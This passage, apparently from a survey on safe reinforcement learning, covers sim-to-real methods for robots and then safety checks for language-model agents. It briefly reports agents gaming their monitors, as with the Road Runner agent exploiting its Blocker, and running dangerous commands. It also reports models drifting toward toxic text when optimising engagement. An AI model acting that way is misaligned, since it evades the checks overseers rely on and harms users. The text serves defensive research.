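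In tests of the system, the real robot made 50 attempts with each of three nut sizes. It failed 11 times in 150 attempts without retries, five times with a simple rule that triggered a retry when the elapsed time alone made success unlikely, and twice with the learned predictor. Much of the benefit therefore came from the opportunity to retry, and the predictor mainly prevented unnecessary retries. For the middle size, 14% of successful attempts included a retry with the predictor, compared with 27% under the time rule.

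The fallback was easy in this task because a robot can always lift a wrench. A moving warehouse robot needs room to stop, so its predictor would have to signal danger much earlier.

The same experiments show that simulated results can badly mislead engineers choosing between policies. An earlier method, which described positions relative to the robot, succeeded in 74% of simulated attempts with the largest nut but only 30% of real ones. Liu and colleagues' policy, which described the wrench's position relative to the nut, succeeded in 88% of simulated attempts and 94% of real ones. The gap between the two was about 15 percentage points in simulation and 64 on the real robot.

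### How much can the real cost exceed the simulated cost?

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a limit on how much worse a policy can do in reality. If C_sim is its expected total cost in simulation and C_real its expected total cost in the real world, then

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · D.

D, the average model error, is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the one that would really follow, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. When outcomes are random, it is the distance between the two probability distributions. L, the sensitivity of future cost to the state, is a Lipschitz constant like the one in SafeOpt.

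The formula adds up the effects of the simulator's errors. An error of D in one step changes the expected future cost by at most L·D, which is multiplied by γ because the future begins one step later. The simulator makes such an error at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.9, L = 1 and D = 0.05. The extra term is 0.9 × 1/0.1 × 0.05 = 0.45. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.7 seems well within a budget of 1, but its real cost could be as high as 1.15. To be certain of meeting the budget, engineers would need a simulated cost of at most 0.55. The bound grows quickly with γ. At γ = 0.99, the same error could add 4.95, and no policy could be certified for a budget of 1. The real cost may be much lower than the bound, since some errors make the simulation look more dangerous than reality.

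### Domain randomization and its weakness

Engineers usually compensate for an inaccurate simulator with domain randomization, which means training the policy in many simulators with different physical parameters. For the warehouse robot, they might vary the floor's grip, the weight of the load and the strength of the brakes. The policy can't rely on any single value, so it tends to cope better with a real floor that differs from all the simulated ones.

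To add a safety limit, engineers typically require the policy's average cost over all the simulators to stay within a budget. A policy can meet this limit and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose its cost is 0.4 on each of nine dry simulated floors and 5 on one wet floor. The average is 0.86, which meets a budget of 1, but the policy's cost on a real wet floor would be 5.

As and colleagues show that domain randomization can fail even without this problem. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, and either may lead to a state that brings both a reward and a cost of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9 and a model error of at most 0.05, the numbers come out as follows:

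| | First action | Second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the costly state in every simulator | 55% | 50% |
| Probability in reality | 60% | 55% |
| Expected cost in simulation | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Expected cost in reality | 5.40 | 4.95 |

If the budget is 4.95, the agent takes the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in every simulator. In reality, that action exceeds the budget. All the simulators are close to the truth, but their errors are all in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't help.

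### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", makes the agent avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ. Training works like this:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random physical parameters and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the current state and action to n further randomized simulators, and let each predict the next state.
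3. Compute the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and add the variances up. The sum v is the disagreement.
4. Replace the cost c by c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy with any CMDP method so that the total of this larger cost stays within the budget d.

For example, four simulators predict the warehouse robot's speed just after it brakes. If the robot was moving slowly, they predict 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 metres per second, with a variance of 0.0025. If it was moving fast, they predict 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7, with a variance of 0.115. With λ = 4, the penalty is 0.01 for braking from low speed and 0.46 for braking from high speed. The robot therefore learns to approach slowly, even if it rarely hits anyone in the simulators. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep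 the policy within budget, and the extra predictions made training only slightly longer.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, using policies trained only in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder impacts incurred a higher cost. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands for speed and turning. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

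On both robots, ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR met the limit in both settings without making the robots noticeably worse at their tasks. The car performed better with SPiDR because the faster policies from ordinary domain randomization often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality. SPiDR also stayed within the limit on the Go1 when the researchers replaced SAC with PPO.

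Two simpler remedies worked less well than SPiDR. In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomization still broke the limit. On the real car, they trained with a stricter budget. This lowered the real cost, but not enough, even with a training budget of zero, which the learning algorithm failed to reach. A stricter budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the predictions differ most.

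The trials measured average cost and were too few to show much about rare accidents. For a single Go1 policy, ten trials without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 26%.

### Simulators that share a mistake

As and colleagues proved that a policy trained with a penalized cost stays within the real budget if, for every state and action, the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest model error. Nobody knows L or the true error without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses λv as the penalty instead. The guarantee then holds only if disagreement is a good enough substitute for error.

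To justify the substitution, they proved that, with high probability,

largest model error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where C₁ to C₄ don't depend on n except through logarithms. The number ε limits how far the real system is from the mixture of randomized simulators. Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves ε unchanged, and ε is where a shared mistake appears. The proof also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread. As and colleagues consider this mild because real systems have noise in their motion and sensors, and acknowledge that without any spread the variance would underestimate every error.

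Suppose the warehouse engineers vary the robot's load across the simulators but model every floor as dry. The simulators might all predict that the robot stops within 1 metre, although it needs 3 metres on a wet floor. Their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. Engineers could add wet floors to the simulators only if they thought of them.

The tests give some evidence that disagreement between simulators can reveal errors they share. In the simulated race car task, the training simulators all left out the forces between tyres and ground, which the test simulator included. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR stayed within the limit. This is probably because the training simulators' predictions differed most during fast driving, when the missing tyre forces also mattered most. An error that affects slow, predictable driving would not coincide with high disagreement in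 this way. Across six simulated tasks, the average penalty was larger than the difference between training cost and test cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

λ was also chosen partly from measurements on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. Engineers then test the policy on the robot and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first test is safe only if the starting value is high enough, which engineers have to judge from their knowledge of the simulator.

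A narrower operating range makes this judgement easier because the simulator only has to be accurate within that range. Suppose engineers limit the robot to walking pace and measure how it brakes on the real floor at that speed, wet and dry. If these measurements support an average model error of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the extra term in the earlier example shrinks from 0.45 to 0.18. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.7 would then have a real cost of at most 0.88, within the budget of 1.

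## How can the two strategies be combined?

Engineers can combine the two strategies by training a policy in a simulator and then letting it continue to explore in the real world within limits. Failures in the simulator supply the prior knowledge that safe exploration needs, and restrictions during operation limit the harm from errors in that knowledge. The warehouse robot, for example, starts with the policy learned in simulation, and a speed limit or a fallback policy contains the harm while the robot learns how the real floor differs from the simulated one.

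The simplest combination transfers only a policy. More closely coupled methods also transfer an estimate of danger, a second policy for escaping from it, or a model of the environment that the agent keeps correcting.

### Raising the limits as the robot proves safe

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, moved a policy from a simulator to a robot arm and let the arm use more force only as it proved safe. The arm had to swirl a cup in a circle while keeping it upright, and a time step counted as unsafe if the cup tilted far enough to risk a spill. They assumed that only unsafe steps cause damage, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T, the largest turning force the motors may apply. This gives the constraint

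p·T ≤ D,

where p is the share of unsafe steps and D is the damage limit. An arm that often tilts the cup may therefore move only weakly. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the policy and sets a new torque limit:

T = D/(p + Δ₁ + Δ₂).

The two extra terms allow for the next batch being less safe than the last. Δ₁ is the probability that the policy commanded at least as much torque as the old limit allowed, since a higher limit would let stronger commands through. Δ₂ is the share of the policy's action probabilities that the latest update could have shifted. In both cases, the algorithm treats every such change as leading to an unsafe step. Δ₂ is about 0.126 for the update size that the researchers used after transfer. If D = 0.5, p = 0.05 and Δ₁ = 0.024, then p + Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 0.2 and the new limit is 2.5 newton-metres. If p were 0.35 instead, the limit would be 1 newton-metre.

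The limit may rise by at most 5% per update. In the simulated tests it started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise to 3, which takes at least 70 updates, or nearly an hour of movement. The test simulator's masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than those in training. Even so, the method kept the expected damage below D, while a fixed limit of 3 caused heavy damage early on. Without either Δ₁ or Δ₂, the method exceeded the damage limit.

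The real arm had so much more friction than the simulated one that the researchers had to start with a torque limit of 1.8 newton-metres. They set the damage limit, D, to 1.3, so the first batch would have exceeded it if more than 72% of its steps had been unsafe. The damage stayed below the limit in three runs. The researchers also filled the cup with almonds and ran the arm for 8.3 minutes at a time. It spilled 7.8 almonds on average, compared with 18.2 without the torque limits.

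The method suits machines that do less harm when they use less force. A drone with too little thrust falls out of the air.

### Learning to recognise danger where failure is cheap

A torque limit restrains the robot everywhere, even where force is harmless. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) instead transfers a safety critic, which rates each action separately. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator. It then learns a harder task while the critic rejects actions it rates as too dangerous.

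The critic's estimate of risk is

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and γ·E[Q(s′, a′)] otherwise,

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to end in a crash three steps later scores 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The score also depends on how the agent behaves after the action. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, and a critic that learned from those episodes would rate even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on episodes where it was already filtering the agent's actions. They also made the agent favour actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, which taught the critic where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

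The method was tested on three simulated tasks. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell only 1% of the time while it learned. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 metres per second. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A robot hand that had to turn a cube further than in practice dropped it less often with this method than with any other, but an unfiltered agent became better at the task.

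Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy the agent tries on the new task stays below the risk threshold. The proof requires, among other things, that the critic's estimates are exact and that the practice data cover all the states and actions that occur in the new task. A harder task is likely to break the second condition, because the agent has to do things it has never practised. Bharadhwaj and colleagues address this with conservative critics, which overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions.

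### Adding a policy that escapes from danger

Rejecting an action helps only if the agent has a safer alternative. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a separate recovery policy to reduce the critic's estimate of risk. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

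The critic and the fallback policy first learn from recorded violations, which here are collisions or toppled objects. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various spots and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. These staged failures can happen outside a simulator, as long as someone can control the damage. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, the method performed much worse without this initial training. Performance fell much less when the critic and fallback policy had the initial training but stopped learning afterwards. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results.

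The task policy has to learn from episodes in which the fallback policy sometimes acts in its place. Thananjeyan and colleagues credit the outcome to the action the task policy proposed. Otherwise the task policy would never learn what its own proposals lead to, and when they tested it without this rule, it rarely completed the task. For shields, Könighofer and colleagues instead recommend crediting the action the robot carried out.

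The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated domains, and about 3 times on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles. A high ratio doesn't guarantee few accidents, though. A robot with 500 successes and 50 collisions scores 9.8, nearly as high as the 11 scored by a robot with 10 successes and no collisions.

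In most tasks, the fallback policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the fallback policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider this encouraging, because the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor. In the warehouse, that would help only if the supervisor had time to react.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu et al., 2023) adds a stage between the simulator and the real world. A task policy and a fallback policy first learn in simulation. The task policy then continues to learn in a more realistic "lab", where the fallback policy overrides unsafe actions. For the warehouse, the lab could be a mock aisle with padded shelves and dummies instead of pickers. Finally, the researchers compute a lower bound on performance and safety in environments the robot has not yet encountered, assuming that these come from the same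 distribution as those in the lab.

### Predicting the next few steps

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a world model that predicts failures over the next few steps. They focused on failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. To collect examples in simulation, they added noise to the pretrained policy's actions and kept the episodes that failed, since similar failures were likely during later exploration. They then kept the world model and the fallback policy fixed while the task policy learned, because there were too few failures to keep training the fallback policy.

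The table gives the average number of failed episodes during a million simulated steps of further training. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's. For the last column, they replaced the fallback policy with a planner that used the world model.

| Task | Full method | With a Recovery RL critic | With a planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a puck without leaving the work area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
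| Hit a ball into a goal without leaving the work area | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

On the vase task, the results varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. The full method reduced failures by 43.6% on average compared with training without protection, but this still left hundreds or thousands of failures per task.

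On a real robot arm, it reduced failures by 73.1% on average over three tasks, each with 50 training episodes. The count includes every failing time step, so one accident may count as several failures. The final reward rose from 308 to 385 on a task with a moving obstacle and changed little on the other two. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task guiding the robot by remote control to record successes, recoveries and failures.

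Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained simulated policies with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO. On the puck task, these methods had average final rewards between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. The researchers suspect that the constrained objectives pushed the policies away from what they had already learned. A standard safety constraint may therefore not work well with a good starting policy.

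### Transferring movements instead of a task

A simulator may not model a task accurately enough for a policy trained in it to work on a real robot. Marker traces on a whiteboard, for example, are hard to model. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) therefore used a rough simulator to teach a two-armed mobile robot a set of movements without giving it any task. Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build.

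In the simulator, the robot earned reward for learning to control different things separately, such as its position, its camera direction and its contact with a table. It lost reward for large or abrupt commands, collisions and excessive force. This training produced a decoder, a network that turns a choice of movement into a sequence of motor commands. The real robot then learned each task by choosing among these movements. If a movement worked differently in reality, the robot could learn from the real reward to choose another.

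Each method that learned on the real robot had 50 minutes per task. The table adds up the results for wiping a whiteboard, wiping it near an obstacle, and two tabletop tasks, including sweeping rubbish into a bag.

| Method | Successful trials after training | Safety violations during real training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLAC | 33 of 40 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the real robot | 0 of 40 | 45 |
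| Simulated policy without further training | 8 of 40 | Not applicable |
| Simulated policy with real-world fine-tuning | 9 of 40 | 130 |

Hu and colleagues reduced violations without a separate component to check each action. But their robot can choose only from movements that it learned in the simulator, and the penalties discouraged dangerous movements without ruling them out. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned policy had nearly three times as many violations as the robot that started from scratch, possibly because it could already reach the board and the table and so touched them more often.

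### Why fine-tuning after simulation can go wrong

Fine-tuning can also destroy what a policy learned in simulation. As and colleagues studied this in more than 100 training runs on three real robots: an arm that lifted a cube, a four-legged robot that followed steering commands, and a small race car that had to park. They used SAC, which learns from stored experience. Unlike a safety critic, SAC's critic estimates future reward, and the policy learns to choose actions for which this estimate is high.

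A critic trained in a simulator overrates some actions in the real world. The policy then chooses those actions more often and takes the robot into situations where there is little data. The critic's estimates are even less reliable there, so the policy updates get worse. As and colleagues call this a downward spiral.

Their analysis suggests letting the critic catch up before each change to the policy. If one critic update leaves a fraction q of the critic's error, M updates leave qᴹ. The resulting error in the policy update is at most proportional to

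β·qᴹ·e,

where β is the policy's learning rate and e is the critic's error before the M updates. With q = 0.95, a single critic update leaves 95% of the error, while 20 updates leave about 36%. A lower β reduces the effect of whatever error remains.

On the real robots, the researchers updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and lowered the policy's learning rate. All three robots improved with these settings, but none improved with one policy update per critic update and a shared learning rate.

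The stored data matter too, because the training data change abruptly if a robot learns only from its first few real episodes. As and colleagues recommend starting with equal shares of old and new data, then gradually phasing out the old. If the simulator's data are unavailable, engineers can run the policy trained in simulation unchanged for a few episodes and store the results before learning begins. Without these episodes, performance dropped noticeably on the four-legged robot and the car, but not on the arm. With the full procedure, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes.

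These experiments had no cost limit, and a person remained responsible for safety. If a robot also relied on its task policy for safety, it would lose both its skill and its protection in a downward spiral. A separate fallback policy that does not change during fine-tuning avoids this problem.

### SOOPER: exploring in a model and falling back in reality

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps such a fallback policy throughout. The fallback may be slow, but it must stay within the budget. Engineers can train it in a simulator, for instance with SPiDR, or on past data. SOOPER also learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses this model to train a second policy, the learner.

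At each step on the real system, the learner proposes an action. SOOPER cautiously predicts the remaining cost in the episode if the robot took that action and then followed the fallback policy, and adds this to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

Suppose, ignoring the discount factor, that the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. If it is predicted to use 3 more, the total is 9 and the learner may act. If it is predicted to use 5 more, the total is 11 and the fallback policy takes over. The prediction assumes that the fallback policy will finish the episode, so the learner can act only while enough budget remains for a handover. A robot that has driven carefully so far can therefore enter places that the fallback policy would avoid.

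The cautious prediction is

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ(cₖ + λσₖ)],

where the sum runs over the coming steps in the learned model, cₖ is the predicted cost and σₖ is the model's uncertainty. With a large enough λ, the prediction is at least as high as the true expected cost. An unfamiliar part of the aisle therefore looks expensive until the robot has gathered data about it.

SOOPER repeats three steps:

1. Run an episode on the real system with the switching rule, and record what happens.
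2. Refit the model to all the data so far.
3. Train the learner inside the model, where it may try anything.

A simulated episode ends when the learner proposes an action that would trigger the fallback policy in reality. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there. Suppose a fast approach earns 10 before it triggers the fallback policy, which would earn another 40, while a slower approach earns 60 without triggering it. The learner will prefer the slower approach. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which leads the real robot to collect data there. As the uncertainty shrinks, the predicted cost falls and the robot triggers the fallback policy less often.

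Wendl and colleagues proved two theorems about this procedure. The first states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The main assumptions are that

- random disturbances are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution,
- the environment's behaviour, rewards and costs change gradually, with known bounds,
- the model's uncertainty range always contains the true behaviour, and
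- the fallback policy stays within the budget in every environment that the initial model considers plausible.

The second theorem concerns regret, the difference in reward between the best safe policy and SOOPER, added up over N episodes:

R(N) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2)·√N).

Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the environment, and it grows slowly if the environment behaves smoothly enough. If we ignore that growth, a hundred times as many episodes would raise the bound on total regret only tenfold, so the bound on average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. The theorem also assumes that the best policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. Some earlier methods explored for a while without regard to reward, so they could guarantee good performance only at the end.

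SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks where the physics differed between the fallback policy's training and the test. The researchers also used it on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs with different random seeds, the car satisfied the safety constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. In a second test, the fallback policy was trained on roughly ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved safely.

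The experiments don't meet all the conditions of the theorems, because SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. In one simulated task, larger values of λ kept the agent within the budget more consistently, while smaller values earned more reward. Like other CMDP methods, SOOPER limits only the average cost.

### When the protection shares the simulator's mistake

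SOOPER's fourth assumption is the hardest to check. For example, a fallback policy trained only on dry simulated floors would brake too late on a wet one. If the initial model also rules out wet floors, SOOPER may predict a further cost of 3 when the true figure is 5. With 6 of the budget of 10 already used, it would expect a total of 9 instead of 11, and let the learner act when it should switch to the fallback policy. Switching earlier might not help, because the fallback policy is unsafe on wet floors.

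A second layer of protection adds much less safety if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the task policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations and the critic misses 1% of dangerous actions. If these errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through in 1 situation in 10,000. If both come from the same mistake in the simulator, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

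The methods differ in how far real data can correct their protection:

| Method | What comes from isolation | What can change during operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable torque limit | The task policy | The limit, which depends on measured unsafe steps |
| Pretrained safety critic | The task policy and the critic | The task policy, but not the critic |
| Recovery RL | The critic and the fallback policy | Both, along with the task policy |
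| Failure-Aware RL | The task policy, the world model and the fallback policy | Only the task policy |
| SLAC | The set of movements | The choice among them |
| SOOPER | The fallback policy and, in some cases, an initial model | The learner and the model, but not the fallback policy |

Held and colleagues' torque limit depends least on the simulator because it uses the rate of unsafe steps on the real robot, though it still relies on the engineers' definition of an unsafe step. Recovery RL can correct a critic that underestimates a danger, but may need a real accident to do so.

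There is some evidence that a cautious fallback policy can tolerate errors in the simulator. In a simulated race car task, SOOPER stayed within the budget even though its fallback policy had trained in a simulator without tyre forces, as in the SPiDR tests. It also remained safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to control commands that ranged from −1 to 1. They attribute this to a sufficiently conservative fallback policy, but how conservative it must be depends on the size of the error, which is unknown.

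Engineers can avoid a shared mistake by basing the fallback on something other than the simulator, such as a simple brake and measured stopping distances. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method that used a hand-written braking rule. The rule kept a simulated robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly because braking does not help it reach a goal. An engineer could use a learned fallback policy for ordinary handovers and a brake for emergencies.

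It also makes sense to test the fallback policy alone before the learner takes control. The unchanged first episodes that As and colleagues recommend for stability could serve as this test if the robot ran the fallback policy during them. But five faultless episodes rule out only failure rates above about 45%, and twenty rule out only rates above about 14%, so the first tests still need low speeds and an empty aisle.

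### How experience in operation corrects the simulator

SOOPER corrects its model after every real episode, but it does not change the original simulator or the fallback policy. If engineers later use that simulator to train another robot, the simulator's errors will affect that robot's training too. To prevent this, they need to correct the simulator using data from real failures and near misses.

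Suppose the robot slides three metres on a freshly washed floor, and the operator's safety margin prevents a collision. Engineers could use the event as follows:

1. Recreate the robot's speed, load and position in the simulator and send it the same commands.
2. If the simulated robot stops after one metre, find the cause, and measure the real floor's grip when wet and dry.
3. Add wet floors to the range of simulated conditions.
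4. Search for further failures under those conditions, and retrain the task policy, the critic and the fallback policy.
5. Install the new versions with a low speed limit, and raise it again as evidence accumulates.

Retraining the task policy alone would leave the robot with a fallback policy that still brakes too late.

The protection also leaves a gap in the data from operation, because when the fallback policy takes over, nobody observes what the learner's action would have done. Engineers can learn from real accidents where a critic underestimated the risk, but when a critic wrongly rejects an action, the robot can't collect the evidence that would correct the error. Engineers can try the rejected action in the updated simulator. If it appears safe there, they can allow it on the real floor at low speed, with nobody in the aisle.

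## How do the strategies apply to language-model agents?

Suppose the warehouse operator also uses a language-model agent to read suppliers' emails, pay invoices and update the stock database. The agent consists of a language model, a neural network that produces text, and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent's state is the text it has read so far. Its actions are also text, such as a reply to a supplier, a payment order or a command for the computer to run.

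Harm is harder to define for this agent than for the robot, whose sensors can measure the distance to a picker. No sensor can detect that an email misleads a customer. Whether an action is harmful also depends on context, since deleting a folder of temporary files is routine but deleting the only copy of the accounts is disastrous.

Isolation looks easier for language-model agents than for robots. A sandbox can run the same operating system and database software as the office, and engineers can restore it quickly after the agent wrecks it. A command deletes a file in the same way in both places, whereas a robot simulator can get floor grip wrong. Developers therefore do most RL for language-model agents in sandboxes. It is harder to imitate the people and outside companies that the agent deals with.

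A deployed agent can explore even if its weights no longer change, because it sees the result of each attempt and can try something else. In *LCO* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote tweets this way to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic in 50% to 80% of runs, although nobody had asked for toxicity.

### Learning the cost from people's judgements

If nobody can write down a cost function for harmful text, people can judge examples and a model can learn from their judgements. This is the approach of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. A single choice mixes two questions, however. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed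 answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore separated the two:

1. For each response, people judge whether it is safe, meaning that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimising −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If one response scores 2 points more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.
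3. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with a higher cost for the more harmful response. Extra terms for the safety labels push the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of safe ones below zero.
4. The language model learns to maximise the average reward while the average cost stays under a limit. This is a CMDP, and the algorithm solves it with a self-adjusting Lagrangian penalty.

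Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they found that hard to enforce with RL, so they limited the average cost instead. Any limit on average cost allows an occasional very harmful response. A stricter limit makes such responses rarer but doesn't exclude them.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. On the test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried fixed penalties with seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones gave smaller improvements than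 the adjustable penalty.

The accuracy of the learned cost is limited by the quality of the annotators' judgements. Annotators agreed on about 67% of harmlessness comparisons, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. The experiments also covered only single replies, whereas an office agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

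Although the method comes from research on safe exploration, Dai and colleagues used it to train a model in isolation. The model produced many harmful responses during training, but no users received them. Crowdworkers did read and label them, and the researchers arranged regular meetings to reduce the workers' stress.

A successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), adds a test before release. Its method trains the model under a pessimistic cost limit and then checks an upper confidence bound on the cost. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost in the test is −0.2 and the margin of error is 0.3. The upper bound is 0.1, so the model fails even though its measured average is within the limit. In experiments with three small language models, the method produced safe models with high probability. The confidence bound accounts for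 chance in the choice of test examples, but it can't correct a cost model that scores a harmful response as safe.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against safety while the model generates its response, rather than during training, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Checking commands before they run

Training reduces harm on average, but an operator may also want to stop a particular payment or deletion. The model's knowledge of danger is not enough for this. According to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, agents often answer correctly that a command to erase the whole disk is dangerous, but fail to notice the same kind of risk during a task, or even run the command themselves.

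A separate program can check each action instead. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a simple language for writing such checks, which take milliseconds to run. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, the program asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the model reconsider.

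The researchers tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers examined the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

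For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results show how well the rules stop dangers their writers already know about. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the robot from a few examples, those rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

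Many organisations already have written policies that could supply the rules. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, used a language model to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and company handbooks, and to translate them into temporal logic. Because some extracted rules are inaccurate, enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. The system therefore learns a weight for each rule. When an agent proposes an action, it finds out which rules would hold with and without the action, adds up their weights, and converts the two sums into probabilities:

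P(act) = e^(sum if it acts) / (e^(sum if it acts) + e^(sum if it doesn't)).

It allows the action if P(act) − P(don't act) is at least ε, a threshold that the user sets.

Suppose two rules, with weights of 2 and 0.5, apply to an action. Both hold if the agent does nothing, which gives a sum of 2.5. If the action breaks only the first rule, its sum is 0.5 and the difference in probability is −0.76. If it breaks only the second, its sum is 2 and the difference is −0.24. With ε = −0.3, the system blocks the action in the first case but allows it in the second.

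In tests with manipulated web agents, ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of rule violations and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. An agent that benefited from the roughly 10% of violations it missed could learn to exploit those misses, as the *Road Runner* agent did with its Blocker.

Despite the similar name, neither system is a shield in the formal sense:

| | Formal shield | AgentSpec | ShieldAgent |
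| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the rules | Engineers | Engineers or a language model | Policy documents, through a language model |
| What it considers | Every future outcome that its environment model permits | The proposed action and what has happened so far | The proposed action and what has happened so far |
| Basis for trusting it | A proof, if the environment model is accurate | Tests | Tests |

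Without look-ahead, a rule can allow a harmless action that makes later harm unavoidable. Suppose a rule stops the office agent from emailing passwords. It would still let the agent set up automatic forwarding to a contractor, because the inbox contains no passwords yet. When a password arrives the next day, the mail server forwards it without further action by the agent. A formal shield would block the forwarding, but only if engineers could model everything that might arrive in an inbox.

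### Searching for failures with emulated tools and users

To test how an agent uses a bank account or a medical database, engineers would normally have to build a working copy of each tool. Ruan et al. (2024), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, instead built ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent orders a payment, the emulator writes the reply a bank's software might give, and no money moves. Another language model reads the record and decides whether the agent did something dangerous, such as paying the wrong account. ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases.

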